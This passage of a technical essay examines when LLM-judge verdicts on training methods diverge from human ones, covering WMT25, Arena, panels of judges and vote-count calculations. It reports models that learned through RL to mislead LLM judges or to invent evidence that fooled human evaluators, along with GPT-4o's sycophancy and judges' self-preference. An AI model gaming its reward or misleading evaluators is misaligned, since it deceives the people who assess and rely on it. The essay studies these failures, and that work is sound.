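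The trained reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than the non-reasoning judges did. But the two kinds had very different effects when used as a source of reward. With the non-reasoning judges, the reward kept rising while the scores given by gpt-oss-120b began to fall. This is a familiar kind of reward hacking, and a researcher who checks the model with a second judge will notice it.

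With the reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores also rose. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Liu and colleagues read its outputs and found that it had learned to mislead LLM judges and that the score was undeserved.

GPT-4.1 wasn't used in training, which would normally be a reason to trust its verdict. But it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, and a judge from another company might have been harder to fool. The judges' instructions already included a rule against answers designed to get a high score, but it didn't prevent the problem.

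Nobody measured $h$, but if people had compared the same answers and almost never preferred the Llama model's, $h$ would be close to zero, and the 90% win rate would mean that $t$ was only about 0.1. The judge would then favour the model however rarely people did, so no threshold $h^*$ would exist. Reading some of the outputs is a spot check, in which an expert looks at a small number of answers without attempting a full evaluation. This is enough to find a gross and repeated flaw like this one, but it couldn't show whether people prefer a method by 52 to 48 or the other way round.

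A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a model trained on its preferences. Even if the judge agreed with people 85% of the time before training, training selects for the kinds of answers on which they disagreed. This probably happened to a lesser degree with AlpacaFarm's panel-trained PPO model, whose gains appeared only in the panel's ratings.

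The problem also affects some methods more than others. PPO, GRPO and best-of-N sampling optimise directly for a high reward, whereas basic DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and SFT on human-written answers doesn't use a judge. When the reward comes from the evaluation judge or a closely related model, the comparison will tend to favour the method that optimises that reward most strongly.

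### The translation contest that people re-ranked

Translation is a rare case where we can compare a ranking before and after human evaluation. The 2025 contest at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, had 36 submissions and another 24 systems that the organisers added, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. That summer, the organisers published an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). It combined the scores of two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with those of three learned metrics, which are smaller models trained to predict human ratings of translations. The organisers warned that some systems had optimised for these metrics, and that a human ranking would replace this one.

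Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter system, ranked first automatically in every language pair that people later evaluated except English–Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results. The annotators, mostly professional translators and linguists, marked the errors in each passage and, for most languages, then scored it from 0 to 100. The table gives a range of ranks where the scores didn't clearly separate the systems, and the ranking includes human translations as one entry.

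| English to | Shy's automatic rank | Shy's human rank | Shy's human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The automatic ranking put Shy first in 15 language pairs, but people rated at least one other system significantly higher in 13 of them, all except Italian and Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of all 16 pairs. The automatic ranking overstated Shy's quality, though Shy was still good for its size and was the best small open system in ten pairs.

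Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy's training may explain the difference. Its developers used GRPO with two rewards. One was a larger version of one of the learned metrics, and the other was an LLM judge that used the same prompt as the organisers' judges but a different model, DeepSeek V3. Other systems that used metrics in training, or to choose among candidate translations, also tended to rank lower when people judged them. Nobody trained Shy without the metrics for comparison, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

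At least two language pairs also need another explanation. For Maasai, the automatic ranking used only the overlap of characters and words with a human translation, which wasn't one of Shy's reported rewards. Shy still ranked first on that measure but sixth with human annotators, though every system's translations into Maasai were close to unusable. For Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. The learned metrics would probably have missed this even if no one had trained against them.

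The two LLM judges did much better on Egyptian Arabic. Both put Shy seventh, and GPT-4.1 gave its five highest scores to the same five systems that people rated highest. The judges' prompt named the target language, which probably helped. But all three learned metrics put Shy first or level with the leader, and they outweighed the judges in the average. For Czech, too, both LLM judges agreed with people in scoring Gemini above Shy, but the three metrics reversed the order.

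The Czech scores also include what looks like self-preference. GPT-4.1 as judge put its own translations second of all the systems, while people placed them seventh to ninth. But Command A, made by a different company, put GPT-4.1's translations first. Both judges seem to have made the same mistake, and an analysis with GPT-4.1 as its only judge would have blamed it on the relationship between judge and author. (Kocmi and colleagues list a single annotator for Czech, so that person's taste may account for some of the gap.)

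### Panels of judges

Using several judges should work well against self-preference. If five judges from different companies each favour only their own company's models, no model is favoured by more than one judge. A panel should also help with length bias when the judges' length preferences differ, as Claude Sonnet 4's and Gemini's do, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

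Suppose people prefer method B to method A by 55 to 45 in 100 comparisons. In ten of the 55, every LLM judge picks A because its answer has a well-organised list. The judges agree with people on the other 90, so each judge gives A 55 wins, and so does a panel of any size. The judges pick the wrong winner even though they agree with people 90% of the time and with each other every time.

When judges are biased in the same direction, it takes a large panel to overcome their errors, even if those errors are independent. The next table shows what happens when several judges like the earlier one, with $s = 0.80$ and $t = 0.70$, vote independently in a contest where people prefer B by 55 to 45.

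| Judges | Majority's $s$ | Majority's $t$ | Agreement with people | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 74.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 83.4% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 88.4% | 51.4% |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 93.7% | 49.6% |

Going from one judge to three raises the agreement rate by nine points but hardly changes the win rate. A panel needs nine judges to pick the right winner, and even then the margin is narrow. Real judges make overlapping errors, as Han and Kim's judges did, so a real panel would do worse.

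Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a recent test of a larger panel, in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, far fewer than eight. Even combined, the models' reviews omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found.

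Letting the models discuss the papers didn't help. After reading one another's reviews, they gave more similar ratings, but the ratings came no closer to the human ones. Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 5.8% of papers when they had read human reviews, and on 11.2% when they had read AI reviews. (The conference's decisions aren't always right either, and the human reviews had helped to shape them.)

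These percentages don't carry over to comparisons of chatbot answers, which are quite different from paper reviews. But a researcher naturally feels more confident when a panel agrees, and here the panel unanimously disagreed with the human decision almost twice as often when the information came from other models.

A panel is still worth having if its members come from different companies and none is related to a method's training data or reward. Leaving out weak members also matters, because on Egyptian Arabic the WMT25 average was less accurate than its two LLM judges.

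When judges share a bias, a few human labels may help more than additional judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, tested a regression that estimates each judge's bias from human-labelled examples against majority voting and other ways of combining judges. The regression had a smaller maximum error than every voting scheme, even with the fewest labelled examples tested.

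## Whose human verdict should count

When people and an LLM judge pick different winners, it is natural to conclude that the judge was wrong. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People and the judge evaluated the same models.
2. People judged the quality that the researchers wanted the method to improve.
3. Other suitable people would pick the same winner.

If a method is meant to produce answers that people prefer, human verdicts should override the LLM judge's almost by definition, because the judge is only a cheap way to predict what people would choose. If the method is meant to produce correct answers or accurate translations, people are also estimating correctness or accuracy, and their estimates can be worse than the judge's. In practice, each premise of the argument for deferring to people fails fairly often.

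### Which model people voted on

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena then explained that Meta had customised it to optimise for human preference and should have made that clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The standard version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which warns that the differences in score are often marginal.

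If an LLM judge had tested the standard version of Maverick and ranked it about 30th, comparing that rank with second place on Arena would have suggested a huge reversal, even though the judge and the voters had evaluated different models. AlpacaFarm's mismatch between PPO and ChatGPT has the same flaw. If the two Mavericks differed mainly in their final training, the votes still show that Meta's customisation worked extremely well on voters.

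Even with the right model, a published score can be too high if the company tested many versions and published only the best result, which reflects luck as well as quality. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. To show the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

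Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks its best score is exploiting that noise. The main disagreement is about how much a company gains this way. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate the gain, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

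A rough calculation gives a figure in between. The Aya copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with margins like that, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average, which would raise the expected win rate from a true 50% to 53%. This hardly matters on a leaderboard of products, but many new training methods lead by no more than that. A researcher who shows people several versions of a new method and only one of the old method gives the new one the same kind of advantage. The remedy is to choose the version first and then collect new votes. Arena promised something similar for companies that test more than ten models in parallel. It would mark their scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

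Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that voters would see any gain. That makes the result more worrying for anyone comparing judges with people, because a method could double its score on a judge benchmark by training on similar prompts, and people evaluating it on other prompts might then see little improvement.

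### What people were judging

People can prefer a method's answers for reasons that have little to do with the method's purpose. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this for PPO, using questions with known correct answers. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, all native English speakers with experience of such tasks, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

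PPO with a reward model trained on Arena votes raised the evaluators' approval rate by 9.4 percentage points over the initial SFT model, but accuracy barely changed. On questions that both models got wrong, the evaluators accepted 46.7% of the SFT model's answers and 70.2% of the PPO model's. The PPO model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming problems and ten computer science and engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness.

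If an LLM judge had rated these models equal, human evaluators would have disagreed, and the judge would have been right. But Wen and colleagues didn't test an LLM judge, and the same tricks might have fooled one, as the Llama model that had learned to mislead LLM judges fooled GPT-4.1. The reading test's answer key also came from people, who had worked without a time limit. So the result is evidence against hurried human evaluation, but it doesn't show that an LLM would do better.

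#### Style and facts on Arena

Arena voters, too, reward traits that a researcher may not care about. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that founded Arena added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'} + \gamma \cdot z)}}.$$

Here $z$ contains the differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold text, each divided by the total for both answers, and $\gamma$ contains the weights that voters seem to give them. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. The scores $\xi$ estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

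The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. An LLM judge that ranked Claude 3 Opus above GPT-4o-mini would have contradicted the original human ranking but matched the corrected one, although both rankings come from the same votes.

Neither ranking is the true one. People who find a well-formatted answer easier to use have a good reason to vote for it. LMSYS acknowledges that its correction, like AlpacaEval's, can remove too much, for example when step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and better.

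In July 2026 Arena began to measure factual accuracy directly. It samples battles and extracts the claims that can be checked on the web. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle". Arena fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to both the votes and the fact checks, giving the fact checks a weight of 25% by default.

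The system has checked more than two million claims, and about 87% of those in ordinary chats were true. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as factual accuracy gets more weight. Voters generally prefer Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models are generally more accurate. Across all models, the correlation between voter preference scores and accuracy scores is positive but weak. A researcher whose method is meant to reduce false statements therefore learns little from an ordinary Arena ranking.

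In effect, Arena lets AI systems partly overrule its voters on factual matters, on the grounds that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. This seems reasonable for claims that a search can settle. But averaging over an answer's claims rewards caution, since an answer with one safe claim scores higher than one with ten useful claims and one mistake. Arena relies on human votes to penalize answers that are accurate but unhelpful.

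#### The GPT-4o update

Sometimes two groups of people disagree. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests before the release generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response, started to withdraw it three days after the release, and called the launch a mistake.

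The testers were closer to judging what OpenAI wanted to improve. They knew its written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, while the trial measured signals such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, which it suspects made the model more agreeable. If so, users in the trial were partly approving of behaviour that earlier users' ratings had produced.

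This is some reason to take expert impressions seriously, even those from a spot check of a few conversations. But the testers were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The case is also famous because the launch went wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so the case can't show how reliable such impressions are.

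An LLM judge might well have made the same mistake as the users. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that LLM evaluators preferred sycophantic responses about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. People's preferences are a better guide than an LLM's on this trait, though a rate of 50% shows only that people were indifferent to flattery.

### Whether other people would agree

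"Human preference" depends on who is judging, though researchers usually treat it as one thing. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Even so, both groups' judgments ranked the six models in the same order.

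Jha argues that this was partly luck. Replacing the experts with the crowd changed each model's win rate, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and changed the gap between two models by 2.6 points. At that rate, two methods 2 points apart would swap places about 22% of the time, and two methods 5 points apart about 3% of the time. (With two raters of each kind per comparison, some of the variation must come from individual raters and not from a real difference between the groups.)

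All three open-weight LLM judges that Jha tested also agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. A judge validated against crowd workers may therefore disagree with experts more than its published agreement rate suggests.

#### Experts and general readers

A writing experiment shows how much the choice of judges can affect the measured benefit of training. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from a prompt with 20 sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 131 general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which,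 and the writers never judged their own work.

| Judges of writing quality | Preferred AI, prompted | Preferred AI, fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers (majority of three) | 17.3% | 62.2% | 44.9 points |
| General readers (majority of five) | 56.0% | 68.9% | 12.9 points |

Both groups liked the fine-tuned writing better, but the gain was more than three times as large among the writers. Before the fine-tuning, the groups also disagreed about the winner. With 150 pairs, the general readers' 56% is indistinguishable from a draw, but *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger version with 516 general readers, who clearly preferred the prompted AI text to the human text. This supports a reversal between two groups of people, with no LLM judge involved.

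Majority voting exaggerates the difference in gains. If each writer has a 27% chance of choosing the AI text, a majority of three will choose it only about 18% of the time. The odds ratios from the larger study imply that individual writers chose the AI text about 27% of the time before fine-tuning and 58% after, a gain of 31 points. For general readers, the gain was about 13 points. (The comparison isn't perfectly controlled in either study, because the prompted texts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned texts came from one model and covered 30.)

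The writers agreed with one another more than the general readers did. In the larger study, kappa on writing quality was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among general readers for the prompted texts. Low agreement alone is not a reason to dismiss the general readers, because an average over thousands of choices can be precise even when one reader's choice barely predicts another's.

The two groups seem to have valued different things. General readers often praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and how a character thinks. A publisher of popular fiction and the editor of a literary magazine could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about the prompted models.

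#### Experts and crowd workers in translation

Translation more plausibly has right answers, because a sentence either keeps the meaning of the original or doesn't. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-evaluate entries from the 2020 WMT contest. The translators read whole documents and marked every error, and a major error usually counted five times as much as a minor one.

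For Chinese to English, the contest's crowd workers had ranked a professional human translation last of nine entries, but the translators ranked it above every machine system. The crowd workers had compared each entry with another human translation instead of the Chinese original, so they may have penalised the professional translation for being worded differently.

Freitag and colleagues also gave crowd workers and a separate group of translators the same task, rating each segment from 0 to 6, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of expertise. According to the published scores for ten entries, the crowd workers put 18 of 45 Chinese–English pairs in the opposite order from the translators who marked errors. The other translators put none in the opposite order. But for English to German the crowd workers reversed only four pairs and the translators one. Expertise mattered greatly for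 one language pair and not much for the other. (The translators gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers one, which explains some of the gap.)

Automatic metrics agreed with the translators more than the contest's raters did. Among the seven English–German machine systems, the contest's human ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.33 with the translators' ranking, while the metrics averaged 0.64. So if a metric had contradicted the contest's human ranking of two systems, the metric would more likely have been right. But the metrics badly underrated human translations, and including those lowered the metrics' average tau to 0.12. The metrics also dated from 2020 and were not LLM judges.

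Crowd workers have similar trouble judging emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a median weighted kappa of only 0.33 between crowd workers and experts, and the crowd workers gave higher ratings than the experts or the LLMs.

#### Physicians and LLM judges

Experts can also disagree with current LLM judges. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for physicians, so it ranks products rather than training methods. In June 2026, 149 physicians made 1,156 blind comparisons of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each physician received questions from their own specialty and judged the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality,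 verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

| Judge | Average tau with physicians | Pairs in opposite order (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 11 |
| All three as a jury | −0.067 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 18 |

The 30 pairs are the six pairs of products compared on each of the five qualities. The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so most of the disagreement was about the order of the other three. GPT-5.5, whose verdicts were included in the jury's, rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians did. This fits Arena's finding that LLM judges favour their own responses.

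These correlations probably make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so the order of that pair was close to random. The physicians also agreed only modestly with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on verifiability. They typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, which isn't long enough to look up much. They may also have rewarded length, since every product did better than its opponents on accuracy when its answer was longer.

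The physicians' ranking might not hold with other questions or other physicians either. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Respondents without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin. But in an earlier study, 12 physicians graded answers to questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system and rated general-purpose tools higher. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may ask the two tools different kinds of questions. If so, each study's ranking could be right for its own questions, and any single ranking from an LLM judge would disagree with one of them.

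### When the judge may be right

For DPO and PPO on Reddit summaries, the human verdict should prevail over GPT-4's verdict with the simple prompt. The aim was to write summaries that people like, and the volunteers read the same summaries as GPT-4 and answered the same question. GPT-4 had no relevant information that they lacked. It is still unclear whether 25 volunteers, mostly from Stanford, are typical readers, and whether they made enough judgments, which the next section takes up.

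The case for trusting the human verdict is stronger at WMT 2025, where mostly professional annotators lowered the same system's rank in 13 language pairs. A single unusual group of annotators couldn't have caused that.

Guanaco-7B's third place is more doubtful. The crowd workers and GPT-4 read the same answers, but the workers may have missed errors that a model this small would often make, and GPT-4 had biases of its own. Their disagreement is good evidence that at least one side was wrong about Guanaco-7B and ChatGPT, but it doesn't show which side.

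To show that the judge was right, a researcher needs evidence that depends on neither verdict, such as an answer key, a web search or experts with more time. Agreement from more LLM judges isn't enough, since they may share its biases. One option is to give experts a sample of the disputed comparisons, mixed with some on which people and the judge agreed, and to hide the methods' names and the earlier verdicts. Without the agreed comparisons, the experts couldn't find mistakes that people and the judge both made. The experts shouldn't see the judge's explanations either, since GPT-4's reasoning swayed some of Zheng and colleagues' labelers.

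If people and the judge were assessing different qualities, more evidence won't settle which was right. A method that makes answers easier to read but slightly less accurate could win among Arena voters and lose with a judge that checks facts, and both results would be correct. The votes are the better guide for a chatbot that writes bedtime stories, but the fact checks matter more for one that answers questions about drug doses, even if most users would have voted the other way.

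## How many human judgments are needed to overturn a judge

Suppose an LLM judge prefers method A, but people prefer method B by 60 to 40. About 200 votes will usually be enough to show that people prefer B. At 55 to 45 it takes about 800 votes, and at 52 to 48 about 4,900. These figures assume that every vote picks a winner and all votes are independent. Neither is usually true, so most studies need more votes.

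### The basic calculation

Let $p$ be the share of votes that B would get in the long run, and $n$ the number of votes. In the usual two-sided 5% test, B wins if its observed share is above $0.5 + 0.98/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.96 standard errors above a draw. The observed share varies around $p$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For B to clear the bar in 80% of studies, $p$ has to lie 0.84 of these standard deviations above it:

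$$p - 0.84\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.5 + \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

The 80% is the study's power, the chance that it detects a preference of this size. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| People's true preference for B | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
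| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |
| 51% | about 19,600 | about 26,300 |

Halving B's lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Getting just the direction right takes fewer votes. If voters favor B 60 to 40, B will be ahead in 95% of samples of about 65 votes, which is partly why 25 to 100 votes were enough to settle all of Han and Kim's clearer pairs.

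Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied a slightly simpler version of the formula to 34 pairs of models with at least 200 untied Arena votes each. In the median pair, voters preferred the stronger model about 82% of the time, a difference that 26 votes would detect with 90% power. But in six pairs the stronger model won 60% of the votes or less, and a typical one of these needed about 500 votes. Two training methods applied to the same base model are more likely to resemble those six pairs.

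Human evaluations have usually been much smaller than this. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, the median human evaluation covers 100 texts. With 100 votes, a study has 80% power only if people prefer one method by at least about 64 to 36.

Small studies also exaggerate the significant differences they find, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. Suppose people prefer B by 52 to 48 and a study collects 100 votes. B needs at least 60 of them for a significant win, so any study that finds one will overstate B's lead at least fivefold. A will be the winner in about one in seven of the significant results. A study that finds a surprising reversal with 100 votes is therefore worth repeating before anyone tries to explain the reversal.

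Lee recommends estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting that estimate into the formula. In one worked example, a method wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies a full study of 731 votes. But with only 50 votes, the margin of error is 14 points. If the true figure were 70%, the study would need only about 60 votes, and if it were 50%, no number would be enough. A pilot can show that one method is far ahead, but for close contests it seems better to decide in advance what lead would matter and make the study large enough to detect it.

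### Showing only that the judge's margin is too large

It often takes far fewer votes to show that the judge exaggerated A's lead than to show that B is better. If the judge gives A a win rate of $j$ and people's true win rate for A is $h$, the number of votes needed to tell the two apart is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{j(1-j)} + 0.84\sqrt{h(1-h)}}{j - h}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the judge prefers A to B in 60% of comparisons and people prefer A in 45%. Showing that people prefer B takes 783 votes, because 45% is only 5 points from an even split. But 85 votes are enough to show that the judge's 60% is too high, because the gap there is 15 points. The 85 assumes the judge's figure is exact, and it rises to just under 100 if that figure comes from 805 prompts. If people are evenly split, about 190 votes are enough to show that 60% is too high, but no number of votes will establish a reversal.

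Having people and the judge read the same pairs of answers further reduces the number of judgments needed. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe for comparing two classifiers, uses only the items on which the two disagree. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 and the volunteers in the DPO study disagreed on 30% of judgments, and the win rates they produced were 11 points apart. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 190 pairs if both read the same ones, or about 320 each if they read different ones.

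Benchmarks with a fixed opponent take many more human votes to check. If human win rates matched SimPO's 22.0% and DPO's 18.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, confirming SimPO's lead would take about 1,700 votes for each method, assuming separate prompts. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) similarly concluded in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* that when people rate each answer separately as acceptable or not, it takes at least 5,000 human ratings to separate two systems whose shares of acceptable answers differ by 2 points.

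Two methods can be called nearly equal only if the whole confidence interval is close to 50%. An interval of 47% to 53% takes about 1,070 votes, even if the observed result is an exact draw.

### Ties

The table counts only decisive votes, meaning those that pick a winner. If people call a share $t$ of comparisons ties, collecting $n$ decisive votes takes $n/(1-t)$ comparisons. In Song and colleagues' evaluation of PRO, people called 56% of comparisons ties. At that rate, collecting 194 decisive votes takes about 440 comparisons. Lee found that ties are most common when the two models are close, so they add the most comparisons to studies that are already large.

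Counting a tie as half a win doesn't change the number of comparisons needed, but it changes which row of the table applies. If half the comparisons are ties and B wins 60% of the rest, its win rate is 55%. The 55% row lists 783 comparisons, but 388 are enough, because ties pull the win rate towards 50% and make it less variable.

### Several raters on one prompt

If two people judge the same pair of answers, the second judgment adds less information than a judgment of a new pair would. They are reading the same answers, and if B's answer happens to be unusually good, both will probably prefer it. With $m$ raters per prompt and a correlation of $r$ between their votes, the variance of the win rate increases by a factor called the design effect:

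$$D = 1 + (m-1)r.$$

Dividing the number of judgments by $D$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would give an equally precise estimate. When the raters have similar overall preferences, $r$ equals their Cohen's kappa.

With $r = 0.28$, 300 judgments are equivalent to 300 independent ones if each covers a different prompt, 234 if two people judge each of 150 prompts, and 192 if three people judge each of 100. Card and colleagues examined human evaluations from a 2019 conference and found that three annotations per item was the most common design.

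More raters can't fully make up for a shortage of prompts. However many people judge the answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions, the effective sample size stays below $80/r$, or about 285 in this example. That is enough to detect a preference of 60 to 40 but not one of 55 to 45. (This matters if the claim is about prompts in general. For a claim about those 80 questions alone, more raters do help.)

Experiments with real ratings support spreading judgments over more items. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to simulate repeated studies. They recommend one rating per item when the budget is fixed, because additional items stabilize the ranking of systems more than second ratings would. They also recommend giving each rater an equal share of the work and having the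 same person rate every system's output for a given input.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached the same conclusion for a measure that counts wins, but found the opposite for measures based on the average size of errors. Having two raters judge a few prompts is still useful, because $r$ can't be estimated otherwise.

### The DPO result, recalculated

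In the study of Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues drew 150 pairs of summaries from DPO and PPO and assigned two volunteers to each pair. One volunteer didn't respond, which left 275 judgments, or 272 excluding ties. The volunteers preferred DPO in 58% of these 272 and agreed on 65% of the pairs that two people had judged.

Two people who each choose DPO 58% of the time would agree by chance on $0.58^2 + 0.42^2$, or about 51%, of pairs. The correlation is $(0.65 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51)$, or about 0.28. With an average of 1.8 judgments per pair, the design effect is about 1.23, so the 272 judgments carry about as much information as 220 independent ones. The 95% interval for DPO's win rate widens from 52–64% to roughly 51–65%, and its lower end is still just above a draw.

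The number of volunteers is a bigger concern. The study had 25, but losing one removed exactly 25 judgments from this match-up, so it appears that each volunteer judged only one match-up and only 11 people compared DPO with PPO, each judging 25 pairs. If some of them preferred short summaries, they would have favoured DPO repeatedly, and their 25 votes would not be independent.

Correlation within a rater's votes increases the design effect just as correlation within a prompt does, but each rater has about 25 votes, compared with two per prompt. A correlation of only 0.024 would reduce the effective sample size to about 150, and 58% could no longer be distinguished from a draw. This would happen if the volunteers' personal rates of choosing DPO had a standard deviation of about 8 points, which seems quite plausible. Checking this would require the individual votes.

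*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measures how ignoring who gave each rating affects the number of ratings needed. In one dataset, people rated the toxicity of social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. A simulation that ignored who rated what needed 500 ratings to distinguish two models by accuracy, while one that kept each batch with its raters needed 2,500. Toxicity ratings may depend more on the rater than summary preferences do, so the increase may not be fivefold for summaries. Still, for the same 275 votes, having 11 people judge 25 pairs each is a weaker design than having 55 people judge five each.

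### Many methods and repeated checks

Comparing five methods with one another requires ten pairwise tests. If all five are equally good and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will show a significant difference at the 5% threshold. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides that threshold by the number of tests. Detecting a 60–40 preference then takes 330 votes per pair instead of 194, for a total of 3,300. With ten methods, it takes about 420 votes for each of 45 pairs, or nearly 19,000 in total.

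A researcher who only wants to compare a new method with four existing ones needs about 1,100 human judgments. But anyone who searches ten pairs for one where people contradict the judge should correct for all ten comparisons, even if the paper reports only one.

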